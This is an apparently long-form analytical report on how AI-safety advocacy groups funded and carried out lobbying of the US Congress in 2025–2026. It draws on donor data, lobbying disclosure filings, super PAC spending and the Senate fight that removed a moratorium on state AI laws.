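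According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave MIRI $1.8 million, almost a third of it on December 31. The matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, 57 percent of the target. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the difference, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his foundation, Good Ventures, has supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs.

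This gift weakens the complaint that major donors were too timid to fund bold proposals, because the halt MIRI wants goes far beyond anything the Center for AI Policy asked of Congress. But MIRI is a charity with old ties to these donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists nearly $16 million from Open Philanthropy over the institute's history. MIRI's total budget also can't be compared directly with a lobbying group's, because much of it pays for research and public communication, and its chief executive, president and researchers did most of the talking to policymakers.

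Larger institutional grants went to groups with broader agendas. Americans for Responsible Innovation got $3 million from Open Philanthropy in August 2024. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* repeats a judgment that the group was probably the safest choice for a donor but not especially short of money. The Future of Life Institute had a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and gave a fairly large grant to Encode. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organizations in 2025, with most of the money going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

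Research groups also had trouble raising money. Apart Research, which organizes AI safety research projects, had raised $619,921 of the $954,800 it sought when its public appeal ended in July 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

Of the nine groups introduced at the start, only the Center for AI Policy closed that year, but dependence on a few donors was common. One person gave the full amount the AI Policy Network appealed for, and two people gave MIRI almost four times as much as its whole December fundraiser. The Center for AI Policy differed mainly in how little it had saved. It had about five weeks of expenses in the bank, while MIRI aimed for two years. Green-Lowe denied that he had planned badly, arguing that his staff was modest given what donors were offering in 2024. His argument is partly fair, but donors who commit six figures after half an hour may leave just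 as quickly, and the group had spent its donations on new employees instead of building a reserve.

### Complaints about wealthy donors

Critics outside the movement thought it had too much money in Washington. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy* summarizes the complaints that Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its concern about extinction might distract Congress from harms AI was already causing. Ethics experts also disliked the idea of donor-funded fellows drafting legislation. Supporters replied that the fellows brought technical knowledge that Congress lacked. Congress did lack that knowledge, but fellows who provide it can still bring a donor's priorities into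 the office.

This coverage may have hurt the Center for AI Policy. In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, someone who had worked in government relations said that articles tying safety groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but didn't know whether this had affected the center's funders. Green-Lowe thought press coverage had become much friendlier by 2025.

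Some people within the movement suspected the opposite, that funders with money or friends in AI companies would avoid any group likely to slow those companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, also funded groups that wanted to slow AI, including the Center for AI Policy. Muehlhauser responded to the suspicion by posting examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing AI companies. Readers questioned some of the names, and he conceded that two were journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

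Donors' politics mattered more once Republicans controlled Congress. After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He said that Open Philanthropy sent such proposals to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that founders would still learn to avoid working with the right. Coefficient Giving has since argued that policy groups need varied funders because a group's funding affects how people receive its message, and that conservative groups do better with recognizably conservative donors.

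In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulations that would suit it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller developers. The exemption counters the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but the company markets itself as careful and may still gain from rules that its larger rivals dislike.

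### OpenAI's subpoenas

Funding also became an issue in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to restructure. During 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the plan, at least seven by NBC News's count. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. One of the nonprofits, Encode, had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

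Calvin objected that the subpoena also sought his private messages about California's AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit is paying for friendly briefs, but contacts with lawmakers have much less to do with that question. Small groups have good reason to fear both the legal bills and the exposure of confidential conversations. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly expressed discomfort. Neither Calvin nor Johnston reported that a congressional office had stopped talking to them.

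### The super PACs

By then the industry had started spending on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it does not coordinate with them. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI and that they would be the counterforce, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Their first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written his state's AI safety bill. One of the committees in Leading the Future's network soon spent $118,350 against him.

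Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million and claimed to have raised $125 million. The $125 million is about 78 times what the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. Election spending and lobbying serve different purposes, so the ratio doesn't measure how much influence each group had on any bill. But a member deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill could now expect a well-funded opponent at the next election, and a visit from a small nonprofit did nothing to offset that risk.

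In response, two supporters of regulation, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with its own super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as support for candidates, but Transformer later reported that the money could not directly pay for advertisements for or against them. In May, Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that could spend it on such advertisements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

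By June 30, 2026, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the fundraising to a backlash against the industry's spending. Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, so most of the money came from others, many of them anonymous. In April, Transformer had found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Industry-friendly nonprofits also hid their donors, but none had yet moved money into super PACs this way. By mid-2026, the super PACs in Public First Action's network had spent $23.3 million on campaigns, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed.

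Employees of Anthropic, Coefficient Giving and several safety research groups also donated directly to candidates, including Bores and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's law, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

Little of this new money went toward explaining extinction risk to Congress. Public First Action works on child safety, help for workers and general safeguards. Donors who wanted to fund warnings about extinction still had to choose among much smaller groups. By 2026, one of these groups, ControlAI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

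## What lobbying disclosure records show

Lobbying records show who lobbied for pay, on which subjects and at roughly what cost. They can be used to partly check the groups' own figures for their contact with Congress. The groups write these records too, but federal law requires the filings, a named person signs each one, and a knowing violation can bring a large fine.

### The disclosure rules

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid contact with members of Congress, their staffers and senior executive officials about legislation, regulations and other federal decisions. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one such contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and preparation for meetings count toward the 20 percent.

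In 2025 an organization that employed a lobbyist had to register if it expected to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm had to register for each client from which it expected more than $3,500 a quarter. An organization that lobbies for itself is listed as its own client and again under any firm it hires.

Registrants use the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* form to report new clients. They list the government jobs each lobbyist has held in the past 20 years, and any other organization that puts more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and helps to run it. A foundation that funds a group but leaves the lobbying to the group's staff can therefore stay off the form. Registrants also list foreign organizations that control or finance the client, which could matter for a group like ControlAI that began in Britain.

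After registering, a group or firm files a lobbying report, or LD-2, every quarter. The report gives estimated spending to the nearest $10,000, although some groups enter exact sums. For each subject area, it lists the bills or issues, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. A group or firm should also report when it stops working for a client, as ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* explains.

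A lobbying disclosure report does not name the members of Congress or staffers whom the lobbyists met, or show how many meetings they held, how long they spent on each issue or what they said. In *Feeling the Elephant*, an essay on AI lobbying data, cainhillier gives the example of a firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in late 2024. One entry in the firm's report listed AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance together, so a reader can't tell which of these took up most of the lobbyists' time and which they mentioned only once. Searching the reports for a word such as "safety" doesn't help much, because companies use it to refer to protecting children online as well as controlling AI.

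Spending figures are also hard to compare. Some organizations include money that doesn't belong in the report, such as the cost of lobbying state governments, according to ProPublica. Some may use tax law's definitions of lobbying instead of the Act's. A group's own figure should include what it pays to outside firms, and each firm reports the same money as income, so adding the two counts the fees twice.

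### Encode's report for the second quarter of 2025

Encode registered as its own client from March 1, 2025, according to the U.S. Senate register. Its next report, in the register of the U.S. Senate (2025), covers April through June and has a posting date of July 21. It gives lobbying expenses of $50,000 under the Act's own definition. With rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from $45,000 to $55,000. The report names two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, and lists no former government job for either. It has four entries:

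- Under defense, both men lobbied on the annual defense bill, S. 2296. They wanted provisions on an AI reliability program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and on reducing risks from weapons of mass destruction when the Pentagon buys certain products. They contacted both chambers and DARPA itself.
- Under government issues, Gandhi lobbied the Senate on H.R. 1, the large budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The entry mentions preemption of state technology laws and grants for digital infrastructure.
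- Under law enforcement, Gandhi lobbied the House on the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI.
- Under science and technology, Billen lobbied both chambers on preemption in H.R. 1 and on the Take It Down Act.

The defense entry is the most informative. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not approve its bill until July, so Gandhi and Billen must have been discussing drafts or proposals. Encode has claimed credit for Senate report language directing DARPA to prioritize AI reliability. The filing partly supports that claim by showing that Encode was lobbying on the subject and had approached DARPA. It does not show whether DARPA or another group had already asked the committee for the same thing.

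The report doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk is half of one entry, on weapons of mass destruction. It's impossible to tell how much of the $50,000 went toward that half. Congress.wiki ranks issues by dividing each filing's total evenly among the issues it lists, which would assign $12,500 to each of Encode's four entries. But H.R. 1 was moving quickly through Congress that quarter and included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so the two men may well have spent most of their time on it.

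### The AI Policy Network

The AI Policy Network made its case about superintelligence much more openly. It registered to lobby on its own behalf on April 15, 2025, and the U.S. Senate register lists its purpose as preparing the US government for powerful AI systems. Skyline Capitol, a small Washington firm, registered to lobby for it from the same day. Skyline wrote on its form that the work would concern "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence," along with AI's opportunities.

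The form names three lobbyists. By early 2026 the network's own quarterly report, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), named the same three and three more. Their former jobs were mostly in Congress:

- Chris Stewart, of Skyline, was a Republican congressman from Utah from 2013 to 2023.
- Clay White, of Skyline, was Stewart's chief of staff and legislative director, and had worked for another Utah Republican, Jason Chaffetz.
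- Liam Anderson, of Skyline, was communications director for Stewart and for Rep. Mike Garcia, and had also worked for Rep. Mike Gallagher.
- Shaun Taylor was deputy chief of staff to Rep. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican.
- Ethan Saxon was deputy chief of staff to Senator Blumenthal, chief of staff to Rep. Mikie Sherrill, and staff director of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee.
- Carrie Adams was communications director for Senator John Fetterman, and had done digital work for Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi.

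The network's next report in the U.S. Senate register added Anderson Ferguson, a congressman until January 2025, to its team. The team could therefore call on former colleagues in both parties, and Stewart and Ferguson could approach members of Congress as former members themselves. The Center for AI Policy had two experienced former aides but no former member.

Most of the available detail for 2025 is about money. According to Legis1, by the end of September the network had reported $264,000 in its own filings, including $124,000 in the third quarter, and Skyline had reported $85,000 from the network. Congress.wiki puts Skyline's total for the year at $130,000. If both services are right, Skyline received about $45,000 in the last quarter.

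Legis1 adds the network's spending to Skyline's and gets $349,000 through September. That is probably too high, because the network should have included Skyline's fees in its own figure. By 2026, the network was listing Skyline's people among its own lobbyists. If it did include the fees in 2025, it spent $264,000 on lobbying in those two quarters. At that pace it would have spent about $530,000 in a full year, less than half of the $1.17 million that Starr told donors the network needed for its 501(c)(4) work. Some of the difference presumably went to work that the Act does not count as lobbying.

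The network's 2025 filings covered eight subject areas, including defense, energy, intelligence and trade. Legis1 links this work to several pending bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems. However, it says only that the bills fit the network's aims. The network's first report of 2026 names 14 bills, including that act. In the report, the network also seeks federal money for research on aligning and controlling AI, and a permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing center.

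The 2026 report repeats the sentence about uncontrolled superintelligence under defense, trade and science. Under trade, it comes just before a list of seven bills, most of them about export controls on chips and other technology. The repetition suggests the network used the sentence as standard text. An aide who discussed smuggled chips with one of its lobbyists might never have heard about superintelligence, even though the report mentions the two together.

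### The other groups' filings

The Center for AI Policy reported spending $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to two Legis1 summaries. It named Waldrip, Forscey and Green-Lowe as its lobbyists and gave the subject as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." The group needed $1.6 million a year, which would be about $400,000 a quarter, so its reported lobbying took roughly a fifth of the budget. Much of the rest must have paid for research, events, its newsletter and administration. Legis1's running totals for the group don't match the second-quarter figure. They rise by only $48,000, from $483,720 through the first quarter to $531,720 through the second.

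Americans for Responsible Innovation was a much larger operation. In the third quarter of 2024 it reported $230,000, according to the U.S. Senate (2024). Its two lobbyists then were Douglass Calidas, once chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, once chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. In its report, the group referred to "responsible governance" of AI and did not mention extinction. It also paid established lobbying firms: $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global, according to Legis1.

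Congress.wiki lists the group's 2025 total as about $2.11 million. Four quarters at the 2024 rate would come to $920,000, so either the group more than doubled its spending or the total counts some of the firms' fees twice. Legis1's figure of $2.81 million since April 2024 may also count fees twice. If it double-counts all $980,000 in fees, the group actually spent about $1.8 million. That would still make it by far the biggest spender of the nine groups introduced at the start, although it is also one of the least focused on extinction.

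Summaries of filings can also misstate lobbyists' backgrounds. Legis1 reports that the group hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, and that the firm's two lobbyists had no congressional experience. But the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Registration* for the firm lists long Senate careers for both. Jonathan Hale was general counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell, Narda Jones was her senior legislative counsel, and both worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation.

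The Future of Life Institute lobbied through the law firm Dentons, which had reported receiving about $450,000 from the institute by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The site describes the subject of the lobbying as AI policy and related science and technology issues. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists one of the Dentons lobbyists, Callie Fuselier, as a former staff assistant to two senators. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has been registered with the U.S. Senate to lobby on its own behalf since September 2023. Congress.wiki puts its 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, but that figure may count some fees twice.

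Two newer groups on the safety side also filed lobbying disclosures. One, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, registered on October 27, 2025. The U.S. Senate register describes its work as educating the public about advanced AI. Its first report (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026) lists the defense bill and six others, most of them about AI chips. Riki Parikh, one of its three lobbyists, had worked for Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet.

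The American Security Fund, listed in the U.S. Senate register as an AI safety and biosecurity nonprofit, hired the firm Uptown Strategies in August 2025. The firm's year-end report, a third U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2026), shows why the lists of bills in these reports can't be taken literally. It names about 20 measures, including the Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023 and a biosecurity bill, all from the Congress that ended in January 2025. They had expired seven months before the fund became a client. The firm most likely copied the list from an older report.

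In the table, a dash means that there is no confirmed detail for 2025.

| Group | In-house spending | Outside firms | Lobbyists named | Bills named | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | $264,000, April–September | Skyline Capitol, $130,000 | Stewart, White, Anderson | None in Skyline's registration | "Uncontrolled superintelligence" |
| Center for AI Policy | $151,756, January–June | None | Waldrip, Forscey, Green-Lowe | None | "Catastrophic risks" only |
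| ControlAI | — | None known | — | — | — |
| Future of Life Institute | None known | Dentons, $450,000 through March 2026 | Fuselier, Fetzer, Hillgrove, Cutts | — | Not in Congress.wiki's summary |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | About $420,000, unconfirmed | — | — | — | — |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About $2.11 million, probably including firms | Kountoupes Denham, Mindset, Navigators, Neil Hill | Hale, Jones (Neil Hill) | Take It Down Act, H.R. 1, spending bills | Not in Neil Hill's registration |
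| Encode | $50,000, April–June | TheGroup DC, from September | Gandhi, Billen | Defense bill, H.R. 1, Take It Down Act | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | — | None known | Steinhauser, Parikh, Knapp | Defense bill and six others | No |
| American Security Fund | None known | Uptown Strategies, from August | Roskam | About 20, all expired | No |

Two groups mentioned catastrophe or superintelligence in their filings. Both were among those whose stated purpose was to prevent such outcomes, so the wording is at least consistent with what they told donors. A group can leave such words out of its filings and still use them in meetings, since it only has to list the issues or bills.

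### ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI US

The U.S. Senate register lists ControlAI's American organization, Control AI US, Inc., as its own lobbying client from July 1, 2025. That date fits the group's statement that it started briefing Congress in the middle of that year. The register also lists the British organization as a client of Akash Wasil from February 2024, so ControlAI had arranged for someone to lobby in Washington more than a year before its own campaign there. The American organization became the client of an outside lobbyist only in March 2026, so its own staff probably did the work in 2025.

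Searches turn up no filing by MIRI or PauseAI US. They don't rule out a filing under another name or through a firm, and even a confirmed absence would not mean that the groups stayed away from Congress. Both had people who met members or staffers. Several kinds of contact can legally go unreported:

- An executive or researcher who visits Congress now and then may spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. MIRI's leaders and researchers may have fallen below this level.
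- A small organization may spend less than $16,000 a quarter. An employee on $60,000 a year earns $15,000 in that time, so a group could employ one full-time lobbyist at that salary and still be under the threshold if its other costs were low.
- Volunteers don't count as lobbyists because nobody pays them, and the Act does not cover appeals to the public to contact Congress. PauseAI US lists grassroots lobbying as one of its three main programs, alongside media work and volunteer groups.
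- A briefing on the dangers of AI may not count if it doesn't concern a bill or some other federal decision.

A group could also fail to file when it should, but nothing suggests that either of these groups did. The register gives a poor picture of the groups that relied most on volunteers and their own leaders. A hundred constituents can visit their representatives' offices without appearing in it, even though a paid lobbyist who sends two emails about a bill may have to.

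### Compared with the industry

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI grew by nearly 170 percent in three years, to 3,570 in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The filings in the table name 18 people. Adding staff from the groups marked with dashes in the table, and from the larger firms that Americans for Responsible Innovation hired, might bring that count to 60, still less than 2 percent of the 3,570.

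The comparison exaggerates the number of opponents the groups faced. Public Citizen counted anyone who reported lobbying even once on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles, so its total includes the safety groups' own lobbyists and many people with no view on extinction. Relabeling probably accounts for some of the growth. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, that anyone already lobbying on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Public Citizen also notes that companies and nonprofits often hire the same lobbyists, so a nonprofit that hires an outside firm may share lobbyists with technology companies.

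Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The watchdog Issue One counted $71 million from eight firms, according to Particle's summary, *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta spent $26.29 million. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, increased its spending nearly eightfold to almost $5 million. OpenAI spent just under $3 million, about 70 percent more than in 2024.

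Meta spent about $72,000 a day on lobbying. The AI Policy Network's in-house spending from April through September was less than Meta spent in four days. OpenAI is a fairer comparison, since AI is its whole business. The two groups that wrote about superintelligence or catastrophe in their filings together reported about $416,000 in the quarters with known figures, or $546,000 if Skyline's fees were separate. OpenAI spent five to seven times as much. The ratio would be somewhat smaller with a full year of figures for the AI Policy Network.

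The companies' totals cover everything they lobbied on, including taxes, privacy and contracts, and most of that money did not go toward disputing warnings of extinction. The groups' bigger problem may have been competition for attention. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reports that national security and infrastructure dominated the debate in Washington, and that the White House's wish for AI companies to succeed largely overshadowed talk of regulating them. According to Sludge, academics quoted by the AP thought AI lobbyists had an edge over impartial policy groups because they presented their visits as education about a fast-changing technology. The Center for AI Policy also offered to educate staffers, but an aide was likely to hear from several companies for every visit by a group worried about extinction.

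Public Citizen argues that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but the count of lobbyists can't establish that. Congress was passing few laws of any kind, and the administration had its own reasons for opposing new rules. The industry also didn't always get what it wanted. Legis1 notes that Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025.

### What the records prove about reach

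A quarterly report can establish that a group contacted a chamber of Congress, but not which offices it contacted. Contact is the lowest level on the scale of evidence, and one message to one junior aide could be enough for a lobbyist to list the House of Representatives. The Center for AI Policy's filings are consistent with its 406 meetings, since three lobbyists could easily have held that many over two years, but they would be equally consistent with half as many. Dividing Legis1's running totals by the number of meetings gives about $1,200 to $1,300 per meeting. That is a plausible cost including preparation and follow-up, though the group held some of the meetings before the period the totals cover.

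The records are better at showing when a group worked on something. If a group later claims that it inspired a provision, a report that mentions the provision before the text became public shows that the group was at least working on it early enough to have done so. Encode's entry on DARPA is useful in this way because it describes a specific provision. A bill number alone is weaker evidence, since the lobbyist could have supported the bill, opposed it or, as with Uptown Strategies, stopped updating the list.

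Lobbyists' former jobs indicate which congressional offices are likely to talk to them. Saxon used to work in the office of Blumenthal, a sponsor of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and could probably get a call returned there. But Blumenthal already favored regulating AI, and the filings do not show that Saxon discussed the bill with him.

The AI Policy Network's reports are the strongest evidence in the register that someone raised superintelligence with Congress. The network's representative signed a statement that its lobbyists had contacted both the House and the Senate on the subject. The statement does not show who listened or how they responded. Better evidence for 2025 came from a House hearing in June, where a witness from the network testified publicly. The lobbying reports omit this testimony because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a committee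 as lobbying.

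## The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws

Encode's lobbying report for spring 2025 mentions H.R. 1, the budget bill in which House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The fight over this moratorium was the largest in Congress that year to involve groups worried about extinction, and their side won. Their allies included Republican governors, bereaved parents, country musicians and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Most of these allies had other reasons to oppose the moratorium, so it is hard to say how much the groups contributed.

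### The House bill

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, then raised the idea at a hearing, as The Verge's Tina Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on May 11, 2025, and approved it three days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts*. With a few exemptions, the bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban included laws already in force, and the bill did not replace them with federal rules.

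Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending out of these bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify.

PauseAI US objected early. In mid-May an online post titled *[urgent] Americans*, which linked to the group's appeal, asked readers to call their senators every day until the provision was gone. The suggested script had callers warn that AI "could cause mass harm within the next few years" and ask their senator to challenge the provision under the Byrd Rule. A commenter replied that Republicans already had a plan for dealing with the rule, and suggested that callers talk instead about the moratorium's effects, which might move conservatives who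 cared about states' rights.

Other opponents wrote about already familiar harms. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition letter sent to House leaders in May, cited the use of AI in hiring, housing, health care and policing. The House passed the bill later that month anyway. On June 3, Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium. She said she would vote against the final bill if the Senate left the moratorium in, a serious threat because Republicans had a very small House majority.

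### Broadband money and a wider coalition

To satisfy the Byrd Rule, Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under his committee's June 5 text, states could keep regulating AI only if they gave up certain broadband funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) compared this version with the House's and warned that either could eliminate a wide range of state technology laws.

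Opponents also warned that, under the new condition, a state that regulated AI might lose its share of not only the bill's $500 million in new money for AI but also the existing $42 billion program to extend internet access, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, examined the danger to existing funds in a June 26 memo, later published as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), and said the text needed fixing. The parliamentarian nevertheless concluded that Cruz's proposal complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. PauseAI US's procedural objection had failed, so opponents had to win a vote.

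By then the opposition was much broader than the AI safety movement:

- **State officials.** In early June, 260 state legislators sent Congress a letter. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organized the letter with Encode, Common Sense Media and two other groups. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors' letter. It praised Trump's goal of AI dominance but rejected any provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.
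- **Child-safety groups and parents.** Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen collected 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. A joint total with Common Sense Media later passed 60,000. In late June, parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.
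- **Musicians and unions.** The country music industry wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. A writers' union and a dockworkers' union also opposed the moratorium.
- **Populist conservatives.** The House Freedom Caucus said states should be able to regulate a technology whose implications Congress did not fully understand, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Bannon attacked the provision on his show, *War Room*.

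Anthropic opposed the moratorium, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it. Amodei criticized it in a *New York Times* op-ed in June, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it.

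Some opponents also worked inside the Senate. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, held a virtual roundtable on June 18 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of their two states. Blackburn publicly discussed the dangers to consumers there, almost two weeks before the vote. Cantwell's office later released a chronology of the fight, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

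### The compromise and the night of the vote

On June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt laws on child safety and the use of an artist's likeness. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also hoped the deal would help her get Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Supporters saw little danger in this condition. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the deal simply named more of the general laws that the moratorium would leave alone. Opponents replied that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so a company could challenge almost any such law in court. The opponents' reading seems more natural for the ELVIS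 Act, which was passed in response to AI.

The Institute for Law & AI had an analysis of the new text ready that night. On Monday, advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation issued a statement calling the clause a loophole that would affect even the ELVIS Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. More than 130 organizations signed a letter making the same argument, including Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The other groups introduced at the start of this account did not sign.

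Meanwhile, Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, were running their own campaign. Nguyen reconstructed the day, mostly from interviews with the two men and with Republican staffers and lobbyists:

- At 8 a.m. Davis called Bannon, told him the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of his show. Afterward, Bannon told Blackburn by phone that his audience would support her if she backed out.
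- By 2 p.m. industry lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn would move to strike the moratorium.
- At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later.
- At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to remove the provision, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on.
- Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse the moratorium at 1 a.m. Davis had been urging the president's aides to keep him out of it, and no statement came.

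At about 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it. The House then passed the Senate's version of the bill, without the moratorium.

The fight was closer than the lopsided vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already against it, Blackburn became the third, and Collins was probably the decisive fourth. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, said that once the deal collapsed, Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this explanation in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, where he quoted it. He added that Tillis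 was opposing all amendments on principle, so even the single dissenting vote may not have been a vote for the moratorium. Chilson's explanation fits Cruz's vote against his own proposal better than Nguyen's reading of the 52 Republican votes as a display of populist power.

### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. Without Blackburn, opponents might still have reached 51 votes with Collins and another Republican, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who also opposed the moratorium. But Collins joined them only after Blackburn had switched, and she might not have gone first. Cruz may therefore have been right, and any claim to have influenced the result depends largely on what changed Blackburn's mind on June 30.

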